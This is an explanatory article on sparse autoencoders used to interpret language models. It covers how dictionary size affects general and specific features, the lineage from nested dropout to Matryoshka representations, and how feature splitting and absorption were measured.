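# Matryoshka and hierarchical sparse autoencoders

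## Sparse autoencoders and the choice of dictionary size

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that researchers train on the internal activity of a larger one, usually a language model, to break that activity into parts a person can understand. It learns a dictionary, which is a long list of directions that each ideally represent one concept the larger model tracks, such as Arabic script or the Golden Gate Bridge. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have all trained SAEs on their own models. Researchers must choose the dictionary's size before training, and small dictionaries tend to contain more general concepts than large ones. Matryoshka SAEs, named after Russian nesting dolls, and other hierarchical SAEs are designed to include both general and specific concepts in one dictionary.

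### Activations, neurons and directions

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and processes them in a stack of layers. At any layer, the model's state at one token is an activation vector, a list of numbers of fixed length (768 in a small four-layer model trained on children's stories). Most SAE research studies the residual stream, a running sum that each layer reads from and adds its output to. *Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2024) describes it as the bottleneck through which earlier layers pass information to all later ones. A poor copy of the residual stream therefore harms the model's predictions more than a poor copy of any single layer's output.

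Individual neurons, the computing units inside a layer, are hard to interpret because one neuron often responds to several unrelated things. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton et al., 2023) describes a neuron in an image model that responds to cat faces and the fronts of cars, and another in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text.

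The usual explanation is superposition. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) showed with small artificial networks that a network can store more features than it has dimensions, though the features then interfere with one another somewhat. A feature here is a property that the model itself represents, and on this account each feature is a direction in the space of activations, which may involve many neurons. A plane can hold only two perpendicular directions, but a space of several hundred dimensions can hold a vast number of nearly perpendicular ones, which interfere little. Superposition depends on sparsity because these small overlaps rarely add up to much interference when only a few features are present at any one token. This is a hypothesis about how networks work, though a fairly well-supported one.

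Bricken and colleagues found a direction of this kind in a one-layer language model with 512 neurons. It responds mainly to Arabic script, which makes up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which the direction is active. The neuron most correlated with it responds to a mixture of non-English languages, so inspecting neurons one at a time would not have revealed the direction.

### How an SAE works

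Let $\mathbf{x}$ be an activation vector of $n$ numbers, and let $M$ be the dictionary size, also called the width, which is normally much larger than $n$. The SAE has two parts. The encoder turns $\mathbf{x}$ into $M$ non-negative numbers, most of them zero, and the decoder uses those numbers to build an approximate copy $\hat{\mathbf{x}}$:

$$\mathbf{f}(\mathbf{x}) = \sigma(\mathbf{W}_{\text{enc}}\,\mathbf{x} + \mathbf{b}_{\text{enc}})$$

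$$\hat{\mathbf{x}} = \mathbf{b}_{\text{dec}} + \sum_{i=1}^{M} f_i(\mathbf{x})\,\mathbf{d}_i$$

Each of the $M$ hidden units is called a latent. Latent $i$ fires with strength $f_i(\mathbf{x})$ and adds its decoder direction $\mathbf{d}_i$, scaled by that strength, to the reconstruction. The function $\sigma$ sets negative values to zero and, in some designs, small positive ones too. Training adjusts $\mathbf{W}_{\text{enc}}$, the directions $\mathbf{d}_i$ and the two bias vectors $\mathbf{b}$.

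Older papers use "feature" both for the units of a sparse autoencoder and for the properties that the model represents. Lieberum and colleagues call the units "latents" and reserve "feature" for the properties. The distinction is worth keeping because training does not guarantee that a latent matches any feature of the model.

Training minimises the reconstruction loss $\|\mathbf{x} - \hat{\mathbf{x}}\|_2^2$, the squared distance between the activation and its reconstruction. It must also push the SAE to use few directions, because when there are more directions than dimensions, infinitely many combinations add up to the same $\mathbf{x}$, and most of them use many directions at once.

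One way is to charge for activity. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, trained SAEs on Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet with a penalty of this type. If every decoder direction has length one, the loss becomes

$$\mathcal{L} = \|\mathbf{x} - \hat{\mathbf{x}}\|_2^2 + \lambda \sum_{i} f_i(\mathbf{x})$$

where $\lambda$ sets the price. (Without some control on the length of the directions, the SAE could dodge the penalty by making every $f_i$ tiny and every $\mathbf{d}_i$ long.) The sum, known as the L1 norm, is a stand-in for what one really wants to limit, the number of active latents, because a count gives no gradient to train on. The stand-in has a side effect. Suppose an activation consists of exactly 10 units of one decoder direction. The SAE then minimises $(10 - f)^2 + \lambda f$, which gives $f = 10 - \lambda/2$. At $\lambda = 2$ the latent fires at 9 when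 it ought to fire at 10, and the same shrinkage affects every active latent.

Another way to enforce sparsity is to fix the number of active latents per token. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2024) does this with a rule called TopK, which keeps the $K$ largest activations at each token and sets the rest to zero. TopK needs no sparsity penalty, so it avoids the shrinkage in activations that the penalty causes. But it also uses the same number of latents for every token, regardless of how much there is to describe.

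Bussmann, Leask and Nanda (2024), in *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders*, relaxed this by applying the limit to a whole batch. For $B$ tokens, BatchTopK keeps the $B \times K$ largest activations wherever they fall. Take two tokens and $K = 2$, and suppose that the strongest latents fire at 5, 4 and 3 on the first token and at 1, 0.6 and 0.2 on the second. TopK keeps 5 and 4 from the first, 1 and 0.6 from the second. BatchTopK keeps 5, 4, 3 and 1, so the first token gets three latents and the second gets one. In their experiments some tokens used a single latent and others more than 80. After training, a fixed threshold replaces the batch rule, so that the result for one token no longer depends on which others happen to be in the batch. (JumpReLU, the design in *Gemma Scope*, learns a separate threshold for each latent during training.)

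### L0, variance explained and downstream loss

L0, the average number of latents active per token, is one of the three main numbers researchers use to describe an SAE's performance. They can set it directly with TopK or BatchTopK, but with a sparsity penalty they have to adjust $\lambda$ and measure the L0 that results.

Variance explained measures how closely an SAE's reconstructions match the original activations. If the activations lie at an average squared distance of 100 from their mean, and the reconstructions miss them by an average squared distance of 28, the SAE explains 72% of the variance, and the fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) is 0.28. *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Nabeshima et al., 2025) reports 72% for an ordinary BatchTopK SAE with an L0 of 40 on Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google.

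Downstream loss measures how much the SAE's reconstruction errors affect the model's predictions. One replaces the activation with its reconstruction, runs the remaining layers, and checks how well the model still predicts the next token. Many papers convert this loss into "loss recovered", a scale on which 100% is the original model's loss and 0% is the loss when that activation is set to zero. For example, if the loss is 2.0 for the original model, 2.1 with the reconstruction, and 12 with the activation set to zero, the SAE has recovered 99%.

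The loss-recovered scale makes SAEs look good because its baseline is a model with the residual stream zeroed out, which performs so badly that almost anything scores well by comparison. Gao and colleagues inserted an SAE with 16 million latents into GPT-4 and recovered 98.2% of the loss. They also calculated that a model without an SAE could reach the same loss with 10% of GPT-4's training compute.

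*Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (2025) gives these measures for two pairs of SAEs, each pair on one model and one dictionary twice as large as the other:

| Model | Dictionary size | L0 | Squared error | Loss recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 768 | 35.2 | 2.72 | 91.5% |
| GPT-2 Small | 1,536 | 39.5 | 2.22 | 94.2% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 16,384 | 43.4 | 1.72 | 98.3% |
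| Gemma 2 2B | 32,768 | 41.5 | 1.59 | 98.5% |

The squared errors are comparable only within a model, since activations differ in scale between models. In the GPT-2 pair, some of the improvement may come from the extra active latents. In the Gemma pair, the larger dictionary has a smaller error with fewer active latents, so its improvement can't come from extra active latents.

### Why the size is a choice

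The number of features in a language model is unknown. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) points out that researchers choose the dictionary width, which is a different quantity from the number of features. Lieberum and colleagues found that wider SAEs give better reconstructions at a given sparsity, so enlarging the dictionary until reconstruction stops improving may not identify the right width. Gao and colleagues note the uninteresting limit of this trend, in which an infinitely wide dictionary has one latent for every possible activation and reconstructs perfectly with a single active latent per token.

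*How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (2026) makes the same point about the L1 penalty with a geometric argument. Suppose two latents with perpendicular directions fire at 3 and 4 to reconstruct an activation, for a total penalty of 7. A new latent pointing at that activation could reconstruct it equally well by firing at only 5, the length of the diagonal. So whenever there is room for another latent, adding one for the combination lowers the penalty, and if the dictionary is wide enough, having one latent per data point is among the best possible solutions.

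This result describes the ideal solution at unlimited width, and SAEs of ordinary size need not behave that way. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) trained networks with 64 hidden neurons on parity puzzles, a task with a known bound on the number of meaningful features. As the dictionary grew from half to 16 times the hidden width, the feature count levelled off, provided the penalty coefficient was at least 0.1. At 0.01 the count kept growing at every size, and at 10 the features disappeared altogether. A natural size can therefore appear if the penalty is right, but the penalty could be checked here against the known bound, and no such bound is available for a language model.

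### What small and large dictionaries contain

Small dictionaries tend to have a latent for punctuation or for cars, and large ones to have latents for commas or for particular makes of car, to use examples from *Analysis of Variational Sparse Autoencoders* (2025). Templeton and colleagues saw this when they trained dictionaries of about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million latents on the same layer of Claude 3 Sonnet. The smallest had one latent for San Francisco, the middle one had two, and the largest had eleven more specific ones. The larger dictionaries also had latents with no counterpart in the smallest, such as a group about earthquakes.

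The main argument for larger dictionaries is that they can represent rarer concepts. For elements, cities, animals and foods, Templeton and colleagues compared how often a word occurs in the training text with whether the dictionary has a latent for it. A concept had an even chance of getting its own latent when its frequency was slightly below one over the number of working latents. A concept that occurs once in a billion tokens would therefore need a dictionary with around a billion working latents. Even the 34-million dictionary had latents for only about 60% of the London boroughs, although the model could list all of them when asked. The reconstruction may still contain information about a concept that has no latent of its own, since "large non-capital city" and "in New York state" can together identify New York City, but that information is harder to find.

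Some latents permanently stop firing during training. These dead latents made up roughly 2%, 35% and 65% of the three dictionaries, leaving the largest with about 12 million live ones. Gao and colleagues later kept the share to 7% at 16 million latents by improving the initialization and adding a loss term that gets dead latents firing again.

Latents are also less reliable in larger dictionaries. *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (2025) tested sensitivity, which is how reliably a latent fires on text similar to the text it is supposed to detect. In the *Gemma Scope* SAEs, average sensitivity was 0.92 to 0.94 with 65,000 latents and 0.85 to 0.87 with a million. General concepts are especially affected, because a larger dictionary may split a general latent into specific ones, or the general latent may fail to fire where a specific one has taken over.

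### The expense of training several sizes

According to the Matryoshka paper by Bussmann and colleagues, the recommended practice is to train SAEs of several sizes and evaluate each, since no single size serves every purpose. The compute for one run grows with the number of latents multiplied by the number of training steps, and larger dictionaries also need more steps. Gao and colleagues found that the number of tokens needed for convergence grows roughly as the 0.6th power of the dictionary size in GPT-2 Small and the 0.65th power in GPT-4, so doubling the dictionary about triples the compute. In *Gemma Scope*, the million-latent SAEs were trained on 16 billion tokens and the 16,384-latent ones on 4 billion, so each large one took about 256 times as much compute.

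If training compute triples with each doubling of dictionary size, all the smaller SAEs in a range together take only about half as much compute as the largest. Training a range becomes compute-intensive when it is repeated for every layer and sparsity level. *Gemma Scope* contains more than 400 SAEs, or over 2,000 counting the different sparsity levels. It required more than 20% of the compute used to train GPT-3 and about 20 pebibytes of stored activations. Even so, Lieberum and colleagues trained the full range of widths, from 16,384 to 524,288, at only one layer in each of two models.

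Training a range of dictionaries also has a drawback that more compute doesn't remove. The dictionaries are separate, and nothing in them records that eleven latents in one correspond to a single San Francisco latent in another. Researchers have to work out the link afterwards by comparing decoder directions or the tokens on which the latents fire.

A single dictionary with both general and specific latents would avoid much of this, but simply making an ordinary SAE larger won't produce one. An SAE that fires both a "punctuation" latent and a "comma" latent on a comma uses two of its limited number of active latents. If the direction of the "comma" latent already includes the punctuation direction, the SAE gets the same reconstruction with one. Sparsity favours the second arrangement, so the general latent is lost.

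## Ordered representations before sparse autoencoders, 2014 to 2022

In a large dictionary, specific latents can take over part of a general latent's role. One way to prevent this is to train the first part of the dictionary to reconstruct activations without the rest. An older method, nested dropout (2014), trained the first part of a code to work alone in autoencoders that compress images. Matryoshka representation learning (2022) did the same for embeddings, the vectors that search engines and classifiers use to compare images or texts.

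### Nested dropout

The hidden units of an ordinary autoencoder have no natural order. Swapping two units along with their weights leaves every reconstruction unchanged, and in a linear autoencoder the decoder can undo any invertible mixing of the units. Two training runs on the same data can therefore produce codes that look unrelated, and nobody can tell in advance how much a shortened code will lose.

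Rippel, Gelbart and Adams (2014), in *Learning Ordered Representations with Nested Dropout*, imposed an order by adapting dropout, a training technique that switches off hidden units at random. For each training example they drew a random cut-off $b$ between 1 and the code length $K$, set every unit after the $b$-th to zero, and trained the network to reconstruct the input from what remained. Unit 5 is therefore never present without units 1 to 4. If $C_b$ is the reconstruction error with only the first $b$ units, training minimises

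$$C = \sum_{b=1}^{K} p(b)\, C_b, \qquad p(b) = \rho^{\,b-1}(1-\rho)$$

where $\rho$ is a number between 0 and 1. This is a geometric distribution, in which each further unit survives with probability $\rho$. At $\rho = 0.9$, unit 1 is always present, unit 10 is present 39% of the time and unit 50 about 0.6% of the time. A unit can reduce the error only when it is present, so the loss is lowest when the most useful units come first.

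### The link to principal component analysis

Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the direction along which the data vary most, then the perpendicular direction with the most remaining variance, and so on. Earlier work had shown that a linear autoencoder with $K$ units finds the space that the top $K$ components span, but not the components themselves. Rippel and colleagues proved that nested dropout recovers the components individually and in order, under four conditions:

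- The decoder is linear, and so is the encoder (the proof also allows a sigmoid on the encoder's output).
- The code has no more units than the input has dimensions.
- Every cut-off from 1 to $K$ has a nonzero probability.
- The decoder directions are perpendicular and have length one.

They describe the solution as unique, though strictly each direction can be flipped in sign and components with equal variance can be mixed. If the last condition fails, nested dropout still prevents reordering the units but allows other changes, such as rescaling them.

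Suppose the data have variance 9 along one axis and 1 along the other. A two-unit linear autoencoder can reconstruct them perfectly with any two distinct directions. But when the cut-off leaves only the first unit, the average error is lowest, at 1, if that unit points along the high-variance axis. The error is 5 if the unit points at 45 degrees and 9 if it points along the low-variance axis.

The proof depends on a special property of PCA, which is that one solution is best at every cut-off. The best three-unit code consists of the top three components, and the best four-unit code adds the fourth. Nested dropout therefore does not make the full-length code any worse in this setting.

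*Regularized linear autoencoders recover the principal components, eventually* (2020) reports that the random cut-offs prevent training from converging exactly to that solution. Replacing the random loss with its average removes this problem, but training then fails to find the optimum efficiently when the code has many units.

### Why late units train slowly

At $\rho = 0.9$, the 100th unit is present in only about 3 of every 100,000 samples, so it receives almost no training. Rippel and colleagues therefore used "unit sweeping", freezing each unit once it converged and moving on to the next. Freezing is fairly safe because early units rarely appear alongside much later ones. When unit 10 is present, unit 30 is present only 12% of the time, so unit 10 can converge while unit 30 is still changing.

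*σ-PCA* (2023) points out that sweeping can need more computation than the purely random version when there are many components. This would be a serious drawback for a dictionary of tens of thousands of latents.

### Retrieval and compression experiments

For retrieval, Rippel and colleagues trained a deep autoencoder on about 79 million tiny colour images, converted each image's code to a string of bits, and arranged the codes in a binary tree. A search follows the query's bits down the tree and stops just before too few images would remain. If each bit split the images evenly, 15 bits would narrow a million images to about 30. On a million entries with 2,048-bit codes, a search took 200 microseconds on average, 15,000 times faster than comparing the query with every code. They mainly measured speed. For quality, they showed examples in which the retrieved images grew more similar to the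 query as the search used more bits, and they acknowledged that their unsupervised methods did not match the best supervised ones.

"Learning Ordered Representations with Nested Dropout" (2014) describes an autoencoder trained to compress photographs of 32 by 32 pixels, or 24,576 bits, into a 1,024-unit code. A sender could encode an image once and transmit as many bits as the recipient's connection allowed. The paper reports that reconstructions from the full code looked very similar to the originals, though the code was a twenty-fourth of their size. It also compares the method with JPEG, though JPEG is poorly suited to images this small.

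### Matryoshka representation learning

Kusupati, Bhatt and colleagues (2022), in *Matryoshka Representation Learning*, wanted to make embeddings cheaper to use. A network computes an image's embedding once, but every later comparison costs more the longer the embedding is. They trained ResNet50, a standard image classifier, to produce embeddings of 2,048 numbers whose shorter prefixes also worked. The loss is

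$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{m \in \mathcal{M}} c_m \, \mathcal{L}_{\text{class}}\!\left(\mathbf{W}^{(m)} \mathbf{z}_{1:m},\, y\right), \qquad \mathcal{M} = \{8, 16, 32, \dots, 1024, 2048\}$$

Here $\mathbf{z}_{1:m}$ is the first $m$ numbers of the embedding, $\mathbf{W}^{(m)}$ is a linear classifier for that length, $y$ is the correct label and $\mathcal{L}_{\text{class}}$ is the usual classification loss. The network computes the embedding once per image and adds up the nine losses. All the loss weights $c_m$ were 1. A later test doubled the weight at length 8, which raised accuracy at that length from 66.6% to 69.5% and lowered it by at most 0.1 points at the longest lengths.

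The main test was ImageNet-1K, a set of about 1.3 million training photographs in 1,000 classes. Kusupati and colleagues compared their single model with nine models, each trained for one length, and with a classifier that used a random selection of coordinates from an ordinary embedding:

| Numbers used | Separate model for each length | Matryoshka | Random coordinates of an ordinary embedding |
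|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 65.3% | 66.6% | 4.6% |
| 64 | 75.3% | 75.8% | 49.5% |
| 512 | 76.2% | 76.7% | 74.9% |
| 2,048 | 76.9% | 76.8% | 76.9% |

They did not repeat the training runs, so the small gaps between the first two methods may be noise. The results still support the claim that one Matryoshka model can replace nine separate ones. The last column shows that ordinary training spreads information across the whole embedding, so a few coordinates on their own are nearly useless.

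Easy images need fewer numbers to classify than hard ones. Kusupati and colleagues started with 8 numbers and moved to a longer prefix only if the classifier was unsure. They reached 76.3% accuracy with an average length of about 37, while a separately trained model needed 512 numbers for similar accuracy. The average was 62 when counting every prefix evaluated for each image.

The retrieval test was to find images of the same class as a query among 1.3 million. The score, mean average precision at 10, is higher when correct images appear near the top of the first ten results. At full length, the Matryoshka embedding scored 65.2 and the ordinary one 62.9. Picking 200 candidates with 16 numbers and re-ranking them with all 2,048 scored 65.3, with about 1/128 of the computation of a full-length search. Kusupati and colleagues put the actual speed-up at about 14 times, although their search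 times (2.05 seconds at full length and 0.18 at length 16) work out to about 11. On a harder set of 4.2 million images in 4,202 classes, the first step needed 64 numbers and the actual speed-up was about 6 times.

*CausalEmbed* (2026) describes the method as widely adopted in recent embedding models. LinkedIn uses it for feed retrieval, according to *Large Scale Retrieval for the LinkedIn Feed using Causal Language Models* (2025), and *X-Embedding* (2026) applies it to patent search with just two lengths, 64 and 1,024. Short prefixes still lose quality. In *MIPIC* (2026), a text model trained this way scored 82.3 on a sentence-similarity benchmark with 1,024 numbers and 73.2 with 16.

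### Random and fixed truncation

Nested dropout draws one random cut-off for each example, whereas the Matryoshka loss uses the same nine lengths for every image. Every image therefore trains the last coordinates of a Matryoshka embedding, which avoids the slow training of late units in nested dropout. The Matryoshka loss orders blocks of coordinates, but the order within a block is arbitrary. For example, coordinates 9 to 16 are interchangeable under the loss because no cut-off falls between them.

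Prefixes with lengths between the trained ones are also usable. A prefix of length 12 scored 60.8 on the retrieval test, between 56.7 at length 8 and 62.9 at length 16. The spacing of the trained lengths matters more. When Kusupati and colleagues replaced the doubling lengths with evenly spaced ones (8, 212, 416 and so on), accuracy at length 64 on a nearest-neighbour test fell from 70.2% to 66.4%, while accuracy at full length rose by half a point.

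The methods also differ in their loss, which determines which coordinates are important. With a reconstruction loss, these are the coordinates that account for much of the variation in the input, which could include the brightness of the background, while with a classification loss they are the ones that help to separate the labels. Either kind of truncation can be combined with either loss, and Finn, Hendricks and Darrell (2014) had already tried random truncation in supervised image networks in *Learning Compact Convolutional Neural Networks with Nested Dropout*. Matryoshka SAEs combine a reconstruction loss with a sum over several prefixes, and Bussmann and colleagues tried both fixed and random prefix lengths.

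### What changes with an overcomplete sparse code

The PCA theorem applies only to codes with no more units than the input has dimensions. SAEs are overcomplete, meaning they have more. For example, Bussmann and colleagues trained one with about 25,000 latents on 768-dimensional activations. PCA yields at most 768 components for those activations, so the theorem doesn't determine how to order the dictionary.

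The best small sparse dictionary also need not be the beginning of the best large one. In a made-up example, every comma has the activation $(2, 1)$, every full stop has $(2, -1)$, the two are equally common, and only one latent may fire per token. The best single direction is $(1, 0)$, the part they share, which one might call "punctuation". It leaves an average squared error of 1. The best pair of latents has one pointing at each activation and leaves no error, but neither latent is the punctuation direction. If the first latent has to be punctuation, the second can match only one of the two marks, and the average error is 0.5. The nested losses can therefore conflict in an SAE, which never happens in PCA.

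Researchers have applied nested dropout to sparse codes. *Enforcing Orderedness to Improve Feature Consistency* (2025) keeps only a fixed number of active latents and then applies a random cut-off to the dictionary. *Rank Ordered Autoencoders* (2016) instead sorted each input's activations before truncating them. The order differs for every input, so this method does not rank the dictionary as a whole.

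Sparsity also affects which latents come first. In a dense embedding, the first eight coordinates contain information about every image. In a sparse code, most latents are inactive on any given token, and a prefix with no active latents gives the same reconstruction for every token. An early latent therefore reduces the prefix losses most if it fires often or strongly. If its direction is perpendicular to the others, the average squared error it removes, which is its importance under a reconstruction loss, is its firing frequency multiplied by its mean squared strength when active.

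One feature is more general than another if it is present whenever the other is, as "punctuation" is for "comma". Ordering features by generality often agrees with the order in a nested representation. Kusupati and colleagues grouped ImageNet classes into 30 broader categories, such as insects and garments, and found that shortening a nested embedding from 2,048 numbers to 8 lowered accuracy by 4.6 points on the broad categories and 10.2 on the original classes. Short embeddings trained separately showed a similar pattern, so the cause is the small size and not the nesting. Eight numbers were also enough to tell kinds of songbird apart fairly well, while accuracy on garments rose by up to 11 points with 16 numbers. Because the classifier used all eight numbers together, its accuracy on broad categories is not evidence that any single number represents one.

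In an SAE, ordering features by generality can give the opposite result from ordering them by how much error they remove. Suppose a parent feature occurs on 10% of tokens with strength 1, and its child occurs on 2% of tokens with strength 5, in a perpendicular direction. A latent for the parent removes $0.10 \times 1^2 = 0.1$ of average squared error and a latent for the child removes $0.02 \times 5^2 = 0.5$, so a prefix with room for only one of them leaves less error if it contains the child. Bussmann and colleagues argue that nested losses push early latents towards "general, widely applicable features", which holds when the general features also remove the most error.

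## How larger dictionaries lose general features, 2023 to 2024

In 2023, researchers first saw general latents split into specific ones as dictionaries grew, and regarded this as a gain in detail. By 2024, they had found that other general latents remain in large dictionaries but fail to fire on particular words for no apparent reason.

### Feature splitting

Bricken and colleagues coined the term "feature splitting". They trained SAEs of 512, 4,096 and 16,384 latents on the same one-layer model and looked for latents that respond to base64, a way of writing arbitrary data as letters and digits. The smallest dictionary had one such latent, the middle one had three and the largest had many more. Each of the three fired on only some base64 strings. One responded mostly to letters, another mostly to digits, and the third to strings that decode to ordinary text. Together they seemed to cover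 the tokens that the smallest dictionary's single latent fired on.

The narrower latents also had more specific effects on the model's predictions. A latent for the word "the" in mathematical prose raised the probability of "denominator" and "theorem", while one for "the" in machine learning text raised the probability of "dataset" and "classifier".

Bricken and colleagues conjectured that there is an ideal set of features, which a dictionary of unlimited size would recover, and that many of these features sit in tight clusters of similar directions. A small dictionary covers each cluster with one broad latent. On this view, dictionary size matters less than one might think, because a small dictionary summarizes a large one. However, they noticed that latents did not form a clean tree as dictionaries grew, because latents at one size could both split and merge at the next.

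This reading works as long as the narrow latents divide the general one in a way that people can recognise. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, found such a split in an SAE with one latent for tokens starting with a capital L and another for tokens starting with a lower-case l. They did not consider this much of a problem, since both latents are easy to find and some purposes need both. Other latents, however, had exceptions that nobody could have guessed.

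### The latent that skipped "short"

One example is a latent that seems to detect words starting with S. It comes from a *Gemma Scope* SAE with 16,384 latents and an L0 of 59, on layer 3 of Gemma 2 2B. The latent fires on "snake", "soggy", "steam", "soccer" and "sax", but not on "short". A separate latent fires on "short" and its variants, such as "SHORT".

To test whether the second latent had taken over the S, Chanin and colleagues trained a linear probe, a simple classifier, on the model's activations to recognise words starting with S. The probe's weights gave them an S direction that didn't depend on the autoencoder. They compared this direction with each latent's decoder direction by cosine similarity (1 for identical directions, 0 for perpendicular ones). The similarity was 0.52 for the general latent and only 0.12 for the "short" latent. But the "short" latent fires about five times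 as strongly, so it adds about as much of the S direction ($5 \times 0.12 = 0.60$, against 0.52).

They then switched off latents one at a time and measured how far the model's score for the letter S fell relative to the other letters. Switching off the "short" latent lowered it by more than 6, while no other latent had an effect above 0.5. When they removed the S direction from the "short" latent and repeated the experiment, the effect disappeared. The model was therefore getting the S from the "short" latent, not from the apparent "starts with S" latent.

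Chanin and colleagues called this feature absorption. A general latent fails to fire where a more specific latent has taken over its role.

### The first-letter test

First letters make a good test because the right answer is known for every token in the vocabulary, and Gemma 2 2B is good at the task. The procedure has five steps:

1. Give the model a few solved examples, such as "tartan has the first letter: T", followed by a new word, and record the residual stream at that word.
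2. Train a linear probe for each letter on 80% of the tokens, and keep the other 20% for evaluation.
3. Find the latents that represent the letter. This takes a probe with a sparsity penalty, which ranks latents by usefulness, and then new probes that use only the best latent, the best two, and so on. Each extra latent counts as a split if it raises the F1 score by more than 0.03. (F1 combines precision, the share of a classifier's positive answers that are right, with recall, the share of true cases it catches.)
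4. Collect the tokens that the full probe classifies correctly but on which all of the letter's latents are silent.
5. Estimate the effect of switching off each latent on those tokens. A token counts as absorbed if the latent with the largest effect has a cosine similarity above 0.025 with the probe, and if its effect exceeds the runner-up's by at least 1.

The absorption rate is the number of absorbed tokens divided by the number that the probe classifies correctly. Suppose the probe correctly classifies 1,000 tokens starting with S, the S latents miss 150 of them, and 90 of those misses pass the last step. The rate is then 9%. The other 60 misses have some other cause or are too ambiguous to count.

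Chanin and colleagues chose the thresholds by inspecting examples. For the split between capital and lower-case L, adding the second latent raised F1 by about 0.08 and adding each later one raised it by less than 0.01, so any cut-off from 0.01 to 0.05 would have detected the split. They expect any required lead between 0.5 and 3 in the last step to give similar results.

### What the test found

Chanin and colleagues ran the test on the Gemma Scope residual-stream SAEs with 16,384 and 65,536 latents. They separately compared the single best latent for each letter with the probe, and no SAE's latents matched the probe's F1 score. Very sparse SAEs tended to have latents with high precision and low recall, and dense ones had the reverse. The best L0 also differed from letter to letter.

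Absorption was more common in wider and sparser SAEs. Greater width and sparsity made the general latents worse, although both normally count as improvements. In Chanin and colleagues' plots, average absorption rates reach roughly a third. Using the same method, Bussmann and colleagues later measured a rate of 0.49 for an ordinary BatchTopK SAE with 65,536 latents and an L0 of 40.

The results cover only layers 0 to 17 of Gemma's 26, because by about layer 18 the model has copied the first letter from the word to the position where it will write its answer. After that, switching off latents at the word has no effect, so this test can't detect absorption in later layers, though it may well continue there.

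Even in the early layers, the test probably undercounts absorption, because it misses cases where two or more latents share the absorbed direction or where the general latent fires weakly when it should fire strongly. It does show that the absorbing latent affects the model's answer, which comparing directions alone would not.

Chanin and colleagues also trained their own SAEs on the first eight layers of two other small models, Qwen2 0.5B and Llama 3.2 1B. Absorption appeared in SAEs with an L1 penalty on both models and in TopK SAEs on Llama, so it is not specific to *Gemma Scope* or its JumpReLU design. They trained too few of these SAEs to rank the designs.

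### Why sparsity rewards absorption

Two features are enough to reproduce the problem. Let the parent and child features be perpendicular unit vectors $\mathbf{p}$ and $\mathbf{c}$. The parent is present in 25% of inputs. The child is present in 20% of those inputs, or 5% of the total, and never appears without the parent. Each input is therefore $\mathbf{0}$, $\mathbf{p}$ or $\mathbf{p} + \mathbf{c}$.

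The natural solution has one latent for each feature. In the absorbed solution, the child latent's decoder direction is $\mathbf{p} + \mathbf{c}$, and the parent latent fires only when the child is missing. An encoder can arrange this by giving the parent latent the direction $\mathbf{p} - \mathbf{c}$. On the input $\mathbf{p}$ the latent then fires at 1, and on $\mathbf{p} + \mathbf{c}$ it gets $1 - 1 = 0$ and stays silent. Both solutions reconstruct every input perfectly, but they use different numbers of latents:

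| Input | Share of inputs | Active latents, one per feature | Active latents, parent absorbed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither feature | 0.75 | 0 | 0 |
| Parent only | 0.20 | 1 | 1 |
| Parent and child | 0.05 | 2 | 1 |
| Average (L0) | | 0.30 | 0.25 |

At least one latent has to fire whenever the parent is present, so 0.25 is the lowest L0 possible with perfect reconstruction. The absorbed solution is therefore optimal, and training the SAE for longer or on more data will not remove it. In this solution, the parent latent does not fire on a fifth of the inputs that contain the parent.

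An SAE with an L1 penalty can also get there gradually. Chanin and colleagues let a fraction $\delta$ of the parent direction move into the child latent and proved that reconstruction stays perfect throughout. The average penalty is

$$0.05\,(2 - \delta) + 0.20 = 0.30 - 0.05\,\delta$$

which falls steadily as $\delta$ goes from 0 to 1, so gradient descent has a downhill path all the way. The proof does not require decoder directions to have length one. If they must, the child latent has to fire at $\sqrt{2}$ when both features are present, and the penalty for full absorption is about 0.27. That is a smaller saving but still a saving.

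A TopK or BatchTopK SAE has no sparsity penalty to lower, but absorption can still help it by freeing an active latent to represent another feature. Chanin and colleagues trained a BatchTopK SAE with an average of two active latents on a toy dataset of 12 features. The parent was present 40% of the time, the child 60% of the time when the parent was present, and each of the other ten 15% of the time. An input therefore had 2.14 features on average, slightly too many for the SAE to use a separate latent for each. With absorption, the parent's latent isn't needed when the child is present, which lowers the average number of latents needed to 1.90, within the SAE's limit. The trained SAE did absorb the parent.

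Real features are less regular than the ones in the table. *Toy Models of Feature Absorption in SAEs* (2024), a follow-up to the first version of the absorption paper, reported that absorption also occurs when features vary in strength or when the child sometimes appears without its parent. In a later version of the absorption paper, when the parent's strength varied a little, the parent latent fired at 0.22 where it should have fired at 1, and it did not fire at all if the parent was somewhat weaker than usual. When the child appeared without its parent 5% of the time, the parent latent fired at 0.67 if the child was present and 1.00 if it was not. Chanin and colleagues call these cases partial absorption.

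The same arithmetic explains how a general latent can disappear altogether. Suppose the parent feature always occurs with exactly one of five child features, each present in 5% of inputs. Separate latents for all six features give an L0 of 0.50. If every child latent includes the parent direction, L0 is 0.25 and the parent latent never fires, so the dictionary can use that latent for another feature. A smaller dictionary with room for only one or two of the children would keep a parent latent for the others. Absorption can therefore be an intermediate stage, in which some special cases have their own latents and the general latent covers the rest.

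The usual quality measures don't capture this loss of general features. At a fixed L0, an SAE with feature absorption can reconstruct more of the activation than one that keeps its general latents intact.

### "Female words" in a small language model

Bussmann and colleagues trained SAEs with between 30 and 10,000 latents on a four-layer model of TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories. In the SAE with 300 latents, one general latent fires on "she", "her", "girl" and female names such as "Lily" and "Sue". The SAE with 1,000 latents has a very similar latent, but it doesn't fire on "Lily" or "Sue", which have their own latents.

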